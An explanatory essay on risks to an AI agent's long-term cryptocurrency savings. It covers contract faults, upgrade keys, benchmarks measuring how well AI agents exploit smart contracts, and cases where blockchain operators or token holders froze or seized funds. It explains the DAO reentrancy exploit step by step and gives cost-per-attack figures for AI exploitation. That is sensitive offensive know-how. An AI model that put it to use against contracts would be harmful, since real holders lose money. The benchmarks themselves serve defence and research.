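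Parity published its library a day after a theft, so haste may explain some of what went wrong. The developers of Balancer, a set of contracts through which people trade tokens from shared pools, had much more time, and several security firms had audited its code over the years. In November 2025 an attacker still withdrew more than 120 million dollars belonging to other users. Smart contracts calculate in whole numbers and must round off fractions, and programmers try to round in the pool's favour. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who were studying AI attacks on contracts in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, attribute the loss to Balancer code that rounded some amounts against the pool.

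Cryptocurrency thefts totaled 3.4 billion dollars in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in The National. Estimates for 2026 before the Binance theft in October range from 2.35 to 2.68 billion dollars. Adding Binance's own figure for that theft brings the total to between 8.7 and 9.0 billion dollars.

These totals include losses from both faulty code and stolen credentials, and the biggest cases show roughly how they divide. In 2025, the Bybit theft, carried out through a compromised signing interface, made up 43 per cent of the total. Balancer and the Cetus exchange, which lost about 220 million dollars through a code fault that May, together made up about a tenth. In 2026, Binance and Bitget account for about three quarters of the total, and the attackers reached both through the systems that sign payments. The security firm CertiK also attributes the year's largest breaches to compromised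 credentials and devices.

So code faults cost much less than stolen access overall, partly because exchanges hold so much of the money. An owner that keeps everything in a contract has a different mix of risks, and these totals don't include frozen funds like Parity's, since nobody stole them. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 real attacks on faulty contracts between 2020 and 2026. The attackers made about 1.1 billion dollars in total, less than Bybit lost in one theft, but the median attack brought in only 49,000 dollars, so small holdings aren't safe either.

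### Contracts with and without an upgrade key

Once a contract is on Ethereum, its code normally doesn't change. Programmers who want to be able to correct it use a proxy, a contract that users deal with directly. The proxy holds the money and takes its rules from a second contract. Whoever has the upgrade key can replace that second contract.

The holder of that key can repair a faulty withdrawal rule or install a rule that sends all the money to the holder, and both are valid upgrades. If an agent's developer or principal has the key, the agent's savings are no safer than in a wallet the developer or principal controls. If the agent keeps the upgrade key on its own server, a thief who breaks in can remove the 2 per cent limit.

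Without an upgrade key, nobody can take the money in this way, but mistakes in the code are also permanent. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in Huang and colleagues' collection used proxies, so the developers of the other 388 could not have repaired the code even if they had found the fault before the attackers did.

Many projects compromise by adding a delay. The key's holder must publish an upgrade and wait, perhaps for a week, before it takes effect, so that anyone who distrusts the new code can withdraw first. The delay works badly with a limit on withdrawals. At 2 per cent a day, the agent could withdraw only 14 per cent of its savings in a week, and it would need fifty days to withdraw them all. It could choose a contract with a fifty-day delay, but then an urgent repair would also take fifty days, and attackers could study the published repair to find the flaw in the old code.

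For that reason, some projects let an emergency committee skip the delay to repair the code. A committee of twelve people in several countries is harder to bribe or threaten than one developer. But if enough members cooperate, they can also skip the delay to take the money.

### What an audit or a proof can guarantee

Auditors read a contract and look for ways it could go wrong. Some projects hire a firm, while others hold contests in which independent reviewers compete to find faults within a fixed period. Neither method can show that no faults are left. An audit also applies only to the version the auditors read, so a later upgrade can make it irrelevant.

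Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee than testing. The programmer states a rule precisely and uses a tool to try to prove mathematically that no sequence of transactions can break it. A successful proof covers every possible input. For the savings contract, the rule could be that withdrawals in any 24 hours never exceed 2 per cent of the balance. Trying to prove this would have exposed the missing addition.

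But the proof covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. If nobody writes that strangers must not be able to appoint themselves owner, the tool won't check for it. A proof that Parity's wallets never pay out without enough signatures would still hold today, because those wallets can no longer pay anyone, including their owners. A proof also rests on assumptions about the blockchain, the software that translates the program, and every other contract the program calls.

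Anthropic measured how much a written rule helps a model find faults in ordinary software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to rediscover 21 old faults in programs such as the database SQLite. The model's informal correctness proofs exposed 8 of the faults when it had to work out from the code what the program was supposed to do, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule that the program broke. Informal proofs are weaker than machine-checked ones, and SQLite is not a smart contract, but the difference suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing which rules to check.

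### How well AI systems attack contracts

Human attackers have to decide which contracts are worth their time. In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues tested how far AI agents could take over the attackers' work. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, has 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The AI agent gets a contract's source code, a private copy of the blockchain as it was before the attack, and an hour. It succeeds if it makes a profit of at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own coin. Each model gets eight attempts per contract. Together, ten models succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550 million in simulated funds.

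The models may have remembered some of that from training, since the original attacks were public. On contracts exploited after the models' training data ended, three models together succeeded in 19 cases, or 56 per cent, and took up to 4.6 million simulated dollars. Two contracts made up 92 per cent of this money, so the total is a poor guide to a typical contract.

The same researchers then ran two models on 2,849 recently published contracts with no known faults, again on a private copy. Each model found two new faults, together worth 3,694 dollars. Running one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5, on all the contracts cost 3,476 dollars, or 1.22 dollars per contract, so an attacker would have made an average profit of only 109 dollars per fault. Four days after the models found one of the faults, a real attacker used it to take about 1,000 dollars.

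At that price, it is worth trying to steal even savings that look very secure. If an agent has $100,000 in a contract and an attacker could take all of it, a $1.22 scan pays for itself when the chance of success is above about one in 80,000. Xiao and colleagues also found that an exploit's revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held and was not clearly related to any of their measures of complexity.

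In February 2026 OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit faults in contract code. It draws on faults that human auditors reported in 40 audits, using 120 faults at launch and 117 in the current version. Claude Opus 4.6 found the most, 45.6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 41.5 per cent of the faults in the repair test and exploited 72.2 per cent in the attack test, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives the attack figure as 71.0 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, which is about six months older. It gives no cost per attempt.

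The attack score warrants caution. It comes from only 24 faults, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, and the attacks took place on an empty test blockchain. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits contracts, found at least four supposedly severe faults in the benchmark that nobody could exploit in practice.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, ran a harder test in early March. They used 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested, so no model could have read about them. The agents had to read the state of the blockchain, obtain the tokens they needed and make a profit, without hints. Five agents tried all 22 cases and failed every time, although the best agent in the detection test recognised 65 per cent of the faults.

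That result was soon out of date, or at least incomplete. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 22 May 2026) reports a new run of SCONE-bench on 12 attacks that became known after 1 January 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, again with eight attempts at each, and took 35 million simulated dollars, about 15 million more than the next model. The paper does not report what the run cost. SCONE-bench is the easier test because it supplies the source code and a large starting balance, but a stronger model probably also explains part of the difference.

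Attacks still cost little in CyberChainBench, from June. Its best overall agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, spent 2.39 dollars on each attack and captured on average 44 per cent of what the original thief had taken. In this test the agent was told which function was faulty and what kind of fault it had, and many of the thefts were old enough to appear in its training data.

Models have improved since then, at least at attacking other software. In May, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of 41 cases on ExploitBench, a set of faults in the part of a web browser that runs code from websites. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 100 per cent for the new model of the same name.

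### Using the same systems for defence

Xiao and colleagues argue that defenders should use these agents too. A programmer can run one on a contract before it holds any money, for about what an attacker pays, and fix any faults it finds. Peng and colleagues also recommend such a scan as a first check. All or nearly all of their agents recognised the faults exploited in 6 of the 22 real thefts, so even a cheap scan might have prevented some of those thefts.

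The attacker still has an easier task. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that an attacker needs only one profitable fault, while defenders have to examine every possible fault their tools report. In Peng and colleagues' wider test, the best agent missed more than half of the known faults. Different models may also miss different faults. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that Echo had three leading models examine the same three pieces of open-source software, and they agreed on only one of 121 possible faults. The study gives defenders a reason to use several models, though Echo sells software security and ran each model only once.

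AI agents are also better at breaking contracts than at repairing them. In CyberChainBench, a repair counts only if it stops the original attack and still lets ordinary transactions through. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9 per cent of the attacks, but only 1.1 per cent of its repairs also kept the contract working for its users. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 23.4 per cent. An owner who installed a repair that blocked ordinary transactions could be left unable to withdraw money, as Parity's customers were.

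People have to check the repairs, which is slow. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible faults in open-source software. By 22 May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and maintainers had adopted 97 corrections. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi told The National that AI has made it cheap to find weaknesses, while fixing them "still runs at human speed".

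A scan before deployment has a more basic limit for an owner that saves for decades, because it uses that year's models and attackers can try again with every later one. An agent whose savings are in a contract that nobody can alter should therefore repeat the scan regularly and move its money if it finds a fault. But the contract would let it move only 2 per cent a day, and an attacker might find a fault that bypasses this daily cap.

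A very small contract is the easiest to defend. Balancer's code had to handle trades among many tokens, while a contract that stores one token and releases a little each day needs few rules, and its author can realistically state them all and prove that the code follows them. An agent could have several models look for anything the author forgot, and then give up the upgrade key. The contract would remain exposed to faults in the token or the underlying blockchain, which the agent can't repair.

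A blockchain's managers may respond to such faults by restricting everyone. On 2 October 2026 the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and settles them on Ethereum, blocked the activation of new programs written for Stylus. Stylus lets developers write contracts in more programming languages than Ethereum normally supports. The council raised the activation fee to about 18 quintillion units (2⁶⁴ − 1), which nobody could pay, and left the network's software unchanged, according to 채 (2026), in *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*.

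The Arbitrum Foundation said AI tools were helping attackers build more sophisticated programs by hand, bypassing the usual development software. Asianet Newsable's *Arbitrum's ARB Extends Weekly Slide After Security Council Takes Emergency Action* reports that the known faults mostly threatened to slow or stop the network, and that the foundation had found no attack that could steal users' money. Existing contracts kept running, and none expires before 20 August 2027.

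The council probably made a sensible choice, since stopping the network would have locked everyone's assets for a while. But while new activations are blocked, a Stylus contract that needs one for an update can't be updated, even to correct a fault. The council also installed a safeguard that can hold back withdrawals from Arbitrum to Ethereum if the network's proof system ever accepts two contradictory answers. Those withdrawals would then have to wait until the council repaired the proof system.

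## When a blockchain's operators reverse or seize holdings

The programming agent's 800 tokens are a number in a record that thousands of computers keep. The number stays the same as long as those computers run software that rejects payments from the agent's address that the agent hasn't signed. The operators of the computers chose this software and can replace it. If enough of them do, the balance can fall to zero without anyone stealing the key or finding a fault in the contract.

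Blockchain operators have already publicly reversed or seized holdings, mostly those of thieves. An AI agent with savings needs to know how many operators must agree to do this, and what would stop them from doing it to an owner who has stolen nothing.

### How many operators have to agree

A validator can leave a payment out of its own block, but the next validator will usually include it. If 90 per cent of Ethereum's validators left it out, the payment would wait ten blocks on average, or about two minutes. The American government put sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, and by that November nearly four fifths of new Ethereum blocks came through services that screened out its transactions. The screening delayed those transactions but did not stop them.

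To shut a holder out permanently, operators must also reject other operators' blocks that contain the holder's payments. On Bitcoin this takes more than half of the computing power, and on Ethereum more than half of the deposited ether. On Sui, a newer blockchain, validators with a third of the deposited tokens, called stake, can freeze an address by withholding their signatures, because Sui confirms a payment only when validators with more than two thirds of the stake have signed it.

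Seizing tokens is harder than freezing them. A freeze only adds a restriction, so computers running the old software still accept every new block, and a majority can impose the freeze on everyone. This kind of change is called a soft fork. A seizure requires a payment without the owner's signature, which the old software rejects. If some operators keep the old software, the blockchain splits in two, and the owner still has the tokens on the old version. This is a hard fork, and no level of support among operators guarantees its success. On Ethereum, the new version needs two thirds of the deposited ether to make its blocks final, but people also have to accept its coins as the real ones. A hard fork can also discard old blocks, which cancels every payment in them, including payments between uninvolved people.

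Contracts on Ethereum hold Arbitrum users' deposits and determine which version of Arbitrum's record counts. Holders of ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, elect the twelve members of its Security Council. Any nine members can replace the Ethereum contracts immediately, and users who object have no old version to go back to.

| | Bitcoin | Ethereum | Sui | Arbitrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a holder's payments for good | Over half of computing power | Over half of deposited ether | A third of stake | 9 of 12 council members |
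| Move a holder's assets without a signature | Hard fork | Hard fork | Software upgrade with at least two thirds of stake | 9 of 12 council members |
| Rewrite the record by a fork | No fixed share | No fixed share, but two thirds of deposits for final blocks | At least two thirds of stake | Council, or a vote of ARB holders |

### The DAO and the split of Ethereum

The DAO was an investment fund that consisted of contracts on Ethereum. It had no managers, and people who bought its tokens voted on which projects to finance. In a sale that began on 30 April 2016, it raised 11.5 million ether, which was worth about 150 million dollars and was nearly 14 per cent of all the ether then in existence.

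Members could leave and take their share of the ether. The withdrawal program looked up the amount owed to the member, sent it, and then set the debt to zero. This order was the fault, because when a contract receives ether, Ethereum runs that contract's code before the sender's code continues. The recipient could therefore request another withdrawal before the program cleared the debt.

Suppose the fund has 100 ether and owes the attacker 10. The attacker's contract requests a withdrawal, and the fund sends 10. Before the fund can set the debt to zero, the contract requests another withdrawal. The fund's records still show a debt of 10, so it sends another 10. After ten rounds the fund is empty. If the fund's code had set the debt to zero before sending the money, the second request would have withdrawn nothing.

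Programmers had publicly warned about this type of fault, and by 14 June a fix was awaiting the members' approval. On 17 June an attacker used the fault to move 3.6 million ether, worth about 50 million dollars. But The DAO's rules required withdrawn money to stay for 28 days in an offshoot of the fund, where anyone could see it. This gave the Ethereum community time to decide what to do before the attacker could spend the ether.

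At the time, Ethereum still relied on miners, operators who compete using computing power, as Bitcoin's do. The first plan was a soft fork, in which miners would ignore any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its offshoots. Researchers then found that an attacker could sabotage the network without paying fees, by sending transactions that required a lot of computation and touched The DAO only at the end. Miners would have to do all the computation before discovering that a transaction was banned, and they can't charge a fee for a transaction they discard.

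The remaining option was a hard fork. Supporters said that the withdrawals were plainly theft and that a thief with more than 4 per cent of all ether endangered the whole network. Because the money was locked, the fork could move it without undoing anyone else's payments. Opponents cited The DAO's terms, which gave its code precedence over any description of it in words. The code had allowed the withdrawals, so they considered the attack unethical but valid. They also feared that the next investors in a faulty contract would expect a rescue, and that governments would learn they could ask for a fork.

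In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87 per cent of the vote favoured the fork, but the voters held only around a twentieth of all ether. On 20 July 2016, miners with roughly 85 per cent of the computing power switched to the new software. The software moved The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract that paid out one ether for every hundred DAO tokens.

Some operators refused, and their version became Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the split now had the same number of coins on both blockchains, except that the attacker lost everything on Ethereum and kept only 3.6 million coins on Ethereum Classic. The exchange Poloniex started trading Ethereum Classic coins within days, so they could be sold for real money, though for much less than ether. Someone who loses a balance in a hard fork keeps only the coins on the objectors' blockchain,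 which are worth whatever the market will pay.

Ethereum's operators have not made such a change since. They left Parity's ether frozen, and in February 2025 developers dismissed calls to reverse the Bybit theft. The thieves had started moving the stolen ether immediately, so reversing the theft would have cancelled many payments by other people.

### Cetus and the validators of Sui

In May 2025 a thief exploited a code fault to take about 220 million dollars from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The thief moved about 60 million dollars to Ethereum. Within hours, and without a vote, Sui's validators began ignoring transactions from the thief's two addresses, which froze the other 162 million dollars or so. Justin Bons, founder of the investment firm Cyber Capital, accused the validators of colluding to censor transactions and pointed out that there were only 114 of them.

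Recovering the money required a software upgrade, and Cetus asked for a vote on it. The Sui Foundation, which promotes the blockchain, ran the vote and set its rules. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, and the foundation left out its own stake to stay neutral. For the upgrade to pass, validators with more than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, and the yes votes had to outweigh the no votes. Anyone who owned Sui's tokens could influence the result by moving their stake to a validator they agreed with. Voting opened on 27 May for up to seven days, but it ended early because validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake had voted yes.

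The upgrade let a new address act as each of the thief's addresses for a single transaction that the developers had specified in advance. The money went to a wallet that requires signatures from four of six keys. Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec hold two keys each, so none of them alone can move the money or block a payment. Cetus proposes payments under its published recovery plan, OtterSec checks them, and the foundation signs only if another signer can't.

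It is hard to think of a more restrained way to seize money, but the validators could later approve another upgrade with a different address in it. The foundation had a reasonable argument for their authority. People who stake tokens with validators choose them to run the network and vote on its rules, though an owner who stakes nothing has no say.

### The Kelp attacker's ether on Arbitrum

On 18 April 2026 thieves took about 292 million dollars from Kelp, a service that issues tokens against deposited ether. They attacked its bridge, the system that moves those tokens between blockchains, then used stolen tokens as collateral to borrow other cryptocurrency from the lending platform Aave. Aave was left with loans that nobody would repay. Part of the proceeds, 30,766 ether worth about 71 million dollars, went to an address on Arbitrum.

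The Security Council took this ether late on 20 April, New York time, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. According to the council's own notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), it replaced the Inbox, an Ethereum contract that passes messages to Arbitrum, with a version that could send a message in the name of any address. The council then sent a message in the attacker's name, which moved the ether to an address that only Arbitrum's governance can unlock, and restored the original Inbox, all in a single Ethereum transaction. The attacker's key was still secret and still worked, but the ether was no longer at the address it controlled.

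Nine of the twelve council members, the minimum required, voted in favour after what one of them, Griff Green, described as countless hours of debate. Ten years earlier, Green was The DAO's community manager and organised the volunteers who tried to rescue its ether. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reports that law enforcement had given the council information about the attacker's identity. LayerZero, whose technology the bridge used, blamed North Korea for the attack.

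The council's supporters said that the seizure affected no other users and kept the money from a state under sanctions, and that the council could not pass the ether on without a vote of ARB holders. Critics were more worried about future targets than about this thief. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* gives their main argument, that somebody could compel a council with this power to freeze anyone. Robby Greenfield, replying to the council's notice, supported the seizure but pointed out that the technique would work on any address. Another commenter complained that the council had no published criteria for using it.

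A court became involved within two weeks, though not in the way the critics had in mind. Charlie Gerstein is a lawyer for people who have won judgments against North Korea in American courts, including Han Kim and Yong Kim, who won theirs in 2015. If North Korea had stolen the ether, his clients could argue that it was now a North Korean asset and that they could collect their judgments from it. With permission from a federal court in Manhattan, Gerstein served a restraining notice and three writs on the Arbitrum DAO by posting in its online forum (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*). An order of 1 May stopped the DAO from moving the ether.

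Aave's company asked the court to lift the order, arguing that "a thief does not own what he steals" and that nobody had proved North Korea's involvement, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026). Meanwhile, 90.96 per cent of the votes in a preliminary poll of ARB holders favoured giving the ether to a fund for Kelp's victims. Judge Margaret Garnett then let the DAO hold its binding vote and send the ether to Aave's company, where it would remain under restraint. The order did not decide whether the victims or the creditors would get the money, according to yyctrader in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*.

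Some voters were glad that the transfer would hand the problem to someone else. One wrote in the *[Constitutional] AIP* thread that it would reduce the DAO's role in "a legally uncertain situation". Another voter asked for a standing policy on handling assets that the council freezes.

A court order was no use to the creditors while the ether was at the attacker's address, because only the attacker could have obeyed it. Once the council had moved the ether, the creditors had someone to serve papers on. The court did not order the council to take assets from anyone, so this case does not go as far as the critics feared. But a creditor or a government can now see that the council can carry out such an order, and that the DAO complies with American courts.

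### The Binance funds

The council seized holdings again six months later. At 00:08 UTC on 30 October 2026, four hours after the first stolen payment left Binance, it took 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB from an address linked to the theft.

Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an article written by AI from the council's notice and a technical analysis, reports that the forced transfers used up the address's next sequence numbers, which invalidated any payments the thieves had already signed with those numbers. It adds that the address, like Binance's own wallet, had given a program permission to act for it, and that the council's message overrode this permission too. At the prices in the article, the assets were worth about 31 million dollars.

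On 5 November Binance asked the Arbitrum DAO to return the frozen ETH and ARB so that it could refill the reserves it had used to cover its customers' losses. Nine people had been able to take the assets in a few hours, but according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), Binance expected getting them back to take about 49 days, with a week of discussion, a week for a preliminary poll, two weeks for the binding vote, and a further wait of about 18 days.

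The binding vote needed a quorum of half the ARB that holders had made available for voting, with a minimum of 150 million. Votes in favour passed this minimum on 2 December, reaching 160.6 million ARB, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close two days later, and the assets could not move until at least 22 December. Holders of less than 2 per cent of the roughly 10 billion ARB in existence were enough to reach the quorum.

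The courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the financial centre where Binance is mainly regulated, issued an injunction on 18 November that lists the Arbitrum Foundation among those holding frozen assets from the theft. Under the conditions for the return described in Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*, Binance can't receive the assets while a court order forbids it, and must give them up if a court later decides that they belong to someone else. Binance must also cover the legal costs and liabilities of the foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, the company that developed Arbitrum. This promise has no upper limit and falls under New York law.

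### An owner who has stolen nothing

The operators in these cases had good reasons to act. Few people doubted that a theft had taken place, the victims were waiting, and the operators said publicly what they had done. Leaving the money where it was would have meant choosing the thief over victims they could help. An AI agent could be a victim of such a theft, and if it can't sue anyone, a council that recovers stolen money might be its only help.

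Whether the agent would get its money back depends on how the operators return it. The 2016 fork paid out to anyone with DAO tokens, so software with a key could have collected its share. The procedure for Binance would exclude an agent, because the Arbitrum Foundation had to confirm who was asking and Binance had to offer contracts enforceable in New York. If thieves robbed the programming agent and the council recovered the tokens, the natural claimant would be the company that runs the agent.

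Operators can also seize holdings from owners who aren't thieves. A validator's software can't recognise theft, so people have to decide what counts as theft. They decided that the withdrawals from The DAO did, even though the code allowed them, and in principle they could decide the same about an AI system that keeps money its developer wants back. Some smaller blockchains have already taken tokens from holders who hadn't stolen them, after disputes over who controlled the votes.

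It is less clear whether operators are becoming quicker to intervene. Arbitrum's council acted about two days after the Kelp theft and four hours after the Binance theft, and the second time for less than half as much money. Its threshold for acting may be falling, or it may only have had a tested method the second time. Two cases are not enough to tell, especially since investigators or the companies involved blamed both on North Korea.

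Ethereum's history is more reassuring. Its operators intervened once, when the network was a year old, and have refused to since, even for Parity's customers. Since they won't change balances to help owners they sympathize with, they probably won't do it to punish someone unpopular, unless a government forces them to.

However, money that stays in one place is easier to take. The DAO's ether was locked for 28 days, and the Kelp attacker left 30,766 ether at one address long enough for the council to prepare. Bybit's thieves kept moving the money, which made a reversal impractical. An agent that saves for decades also leaves its money in one place, and a withdrawal limit of 2 per cent a day would keep it from moving the money out quickly when operators start discussing its address.

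### What it costs to corrupt the record

In the cases so far, the operators acted openly and believed they were right, but operators could also change the record for profit. In *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018), the economist Eric Budish worked out what it takes to prevent this.

Bitcoin pays its miners a total of *P* per block. Competition pushes what they spend on machines and electricity up to about the same amount, because whenever mining is very profitable more people join. An attacker who wants to produce blocks faster than all of them therefore has to spend roughly *P* per block too. If the attack lasts *a* blocks and brings in *V*, it is unprofitable only if

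*a* × *P* > *V*.

The attacker needs to gain *V* once, but the miners must receive *P* for every block, about every ten minutes for as long as Bitcoin exists. Holders bear this cost through fees and new coins that dilute the old ones.

Miners currently receive 3.125 new bitcoins per block plus some fees. At CoinLab's 3 December 2026 price of 56,270 dollars, the new coins are worth about 176,000 dollars per block, or 25 million dollars a day. If someone could gain a billion dollars from a one-day attack, payments to miners would have to be about forty times as high to make the attack unprofitable. The number of new coins per block also halves roughly every four years and will be below 0.4 by about 2036, so long-term owners depend on fees or the price of bitcoin rising enough to offset the decline.

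An attacker with most of a blockchain's computing power still can't sign transactions for someone else's address. The usual attack is to pay someone, wait for the goods, and then replace the blocks that contain the payment. A customer could do this to the programming agent after receiving its work. Ethereum Classic, which had much less computing power than Ethereum, suffered several such attacks. In one, in the summer of 2020, the attacker spent about $5.6 million worth of coins twice, using rented computing power that cost roughly $192,000, according to the analytics firm Bitquery.

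Budish's calculation assumes that attackers can rent machines or sell them afterwards. Bitcoin miners use machines that are useless for anything else, so an attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would also destroy the attacker's investment in them. Budish accepts this point. But this protection depends on attackers fearing a collapse, so it won't deter someone who wants one, such as a hostile state or a speculator who has bet on a lower price.

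Ethereum's deposits are a stronger defence because the network can destroy them. If validators had 36 million ether on deposit, a third of it would be worth about 19 billion dollars at early December's price. Budish, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden later found that such penalties make attacks more expensive, provided messages between honest operators arrive reliably.

But the penalty is for breaking the rules, and in a hard fork the operators change them. Validators who agreed to empty an address would be following the new rules and would keep their deposits. They would lose income only if users left in protest. This gives an owner some protection if other owners worry about how it is treated, but very little if most users would be glad to see it go. Nobody is likely to organise a fork over one agent's 800 tokens, but a single rule change could cover every address that belongs to an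 AI agent, and *V* would then be the combined value of their holdings.

### Bitcoin and the quantum freeze

Bitcoin is the hardest of these blockchains to change, and it has no council that could reverse a theft. Its operators discarded several hours of blocks in August 2010, after a software fault let someone create 184 billion bitcoins, but Bitcoin was then a hobby for a small group of people. After thieves took 7,000 bitcoins from the exchange Binance in May 2019, its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, publicly considered paying miners to replace the blocks containing the theft. He decided against it, partly because it would damage Bitcoin's credibility.

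The current dispute is about owners who are not accused of wrongdoing. A large enough quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones, using a method the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a machine, but anyone who had one could spend any coins whose public key is visible on the blockchain. About 1.7 million bitcoins are in an early format that always shows the public key. Researchers believe that more than a million of these belong to Bitcoin's inventor, who has not moved them for over fifteen years. Other coins are exposed because their addresses have already been used to make a payment, which reveals the key.

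In July 2025 the security engineer Jameson Lopp and five co-authors published a proposal to freeze such coins before anyone can steal them. They estimated that about a quarter of all bitcoins had a visible public key. Under the proposal, the network would stop accepting payments to the old types of address three years after Bitcoin introduces a new type that resists quantum computers. Two years later, it would reject the old signatures, and coins still at the old addresses would be frozen. A possible later step would let owners recover them by proving they know the recovery phrase behind the key.

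Lopp argues that without a freeze the coins would go to whoever builds the machine first, who has no better claim to them than any other thief, and that a sudden sale of millions of bitcoins would hurt everyone else. He also thinks a deadline is the only way to get people to move their coins in time. Opponents answer that a key is supposed to be enough to keep a bitcoin, however long its owner waits to move it. The freeze would take coins from some rightful owners, such as heirs who find a key too late or people in prison, to prevent thefts that may never happen. Opponents also say that once the network has invalidated one group's keys for the common good, people will propose doing the same to other groups. A compromise called Hourglass would let people keep spending the oldest coins, but only a few per block, so that a thief could not sell them all at once.

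A freeze would be a soft fork, so it would not need everyone's agreement. If most miners enforced it and the exchanges accepted it, payments from old addresses would fail even for holders who kept the old software.

An AI agent that is running and paying attention could easily move its coins within five years, but one whose operator has switched it off could miss the deadline. If someone else then restarts it from a saved copy, it will still have its key but won't be able to use it. The later recovery step might not help, because it requires a recovery phrase, and an agent whose software picked a random number as its key never had one.

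## When token holders vote to take assets

Bitcoin has no formal vote, so the fate of its oldest coins depends on what software miners and exchanges choose to run. Many newer blockchains, and many applications on Ethereum, instead let holders of a "governance token" vote on the protocol's rules or treasury. Anyone can buy these tokens, and each usually carries one vote. Holders have voted to take assets from people who hadn't stolen anything.

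### How a vote moves money

A proposal is usually a small program with a description in ordinary language. Anyone with a minimum number of tokens can submit one. After a delay, the voting contract takes a snapshot of all balances, which fixes how many votes each address has, and voting opens for several days. Holders can vote themselves or delegate their votes to someone else. The proposal passes if it wins a majority and enough tokens are voted to reach a quorum. In many DAOs, the program runs automatically about two days later, with all the DAO's powers over its treasury. If the DAO controls an upgrade key, the program can also replace the code that protects users' deposits.

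The voting contract doesn't check that a proposal's program matches its description. In May 2023 an attacker sent the DAO behind Tornado Cash a proposal that closely resembled one its members had already approved, except that the new program could destroy itself. After the proposal passed, the attacker destroyed the program, put different code in its place and withdrew governance tokens.

### The price of a majority

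Suppose a DAO has issued 100 million tokens that trade at 50 cents, and its treasury holds 10 million dollars in stablecoins. If 5 per cent of the tokens usually vote, an attacker with slightly more than 5 million tokens can outvote everyone who turns up. At the market price these cost 2.5 million dollars. Even if they become worthless after the theft, the attacker makes a profit of 7.5 million. At a turnout of 20 per cent, the tokens would cost as much as the treasury holds. (In practice, buying so many would push up the price, which helps the DAO.)

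Borrowing tokens is much cheaper than buying them. At 10 per cent interest a year, borrowing 2.5 million dollars' worth for a week costs about 4,800 dollars. The attacker has to put up collateral but gets it back on returning the tokens, and the lender bears any fall in their price. The attacker could also pay holders for their votes. Someone with 0.01 per cent of the tokens has a 1,000-dollar share in the treasury and almost no chance of deciding the vote, so even a few dollars may look like a good offer.

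A turnout of 5 per cent is realistic, because that was the average share of all tokens that voted in 26 DAOs, according to March 2024 data in *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024). In six of these DAOs, at least one address held more tokens than all the delegates combined could vote with. Ampleforth's treasury, excluding its own governance tokens, was worth about five times as much as the tokens that holders had delegated for voting. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) found that the three or four largest holders could have decided almost every vote on the four platforms it studied.

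Attackers can't always find enough tokens to buy, though. The supply on the two biggest decentralised exchanges exceeded the usual number of votes in only two of the 26 DAOs. More tokens may have been available on other exchanges.

Small, neglected treasuries are easier targets. In November 2023 someone spent ten hours buying tokens of Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned investment protocol, and proposed to take control of its remaining assets. The attacker voted and then sold the tokens before voting closed. That left the attacker with fewer tokens than a proposal requires, so anyone could have cancelled it, but nobody did. A founder's call for help brought in just enough opposing votes to defeat it.

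Six days later a second attacker arrived with more tokens. By then the members had their own proposal, which would have made the assets permanently inaccessible, and the attacker had bought tokens too late to vote on it. Neither side wanted the proposal to take effect, so they negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions. The attacker withdrew for about $10,000, paid through an escrow contract. The threat worked because the members' vote was due to finish first.

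### Beanstalk's borrowed majority

Beanstalk issued a dollar stablecoin called Bean. People who deposited Beans or certain related tokens received votes in proportion to their deposits. Most proposals had to finish a full voting period, but an emergency route let any proposal take effect sooner if it was at least 24 hours old and had two thirds of the votes. On that route, the contract counted deposits at the moment of execution instead of using an earlier snapshot.

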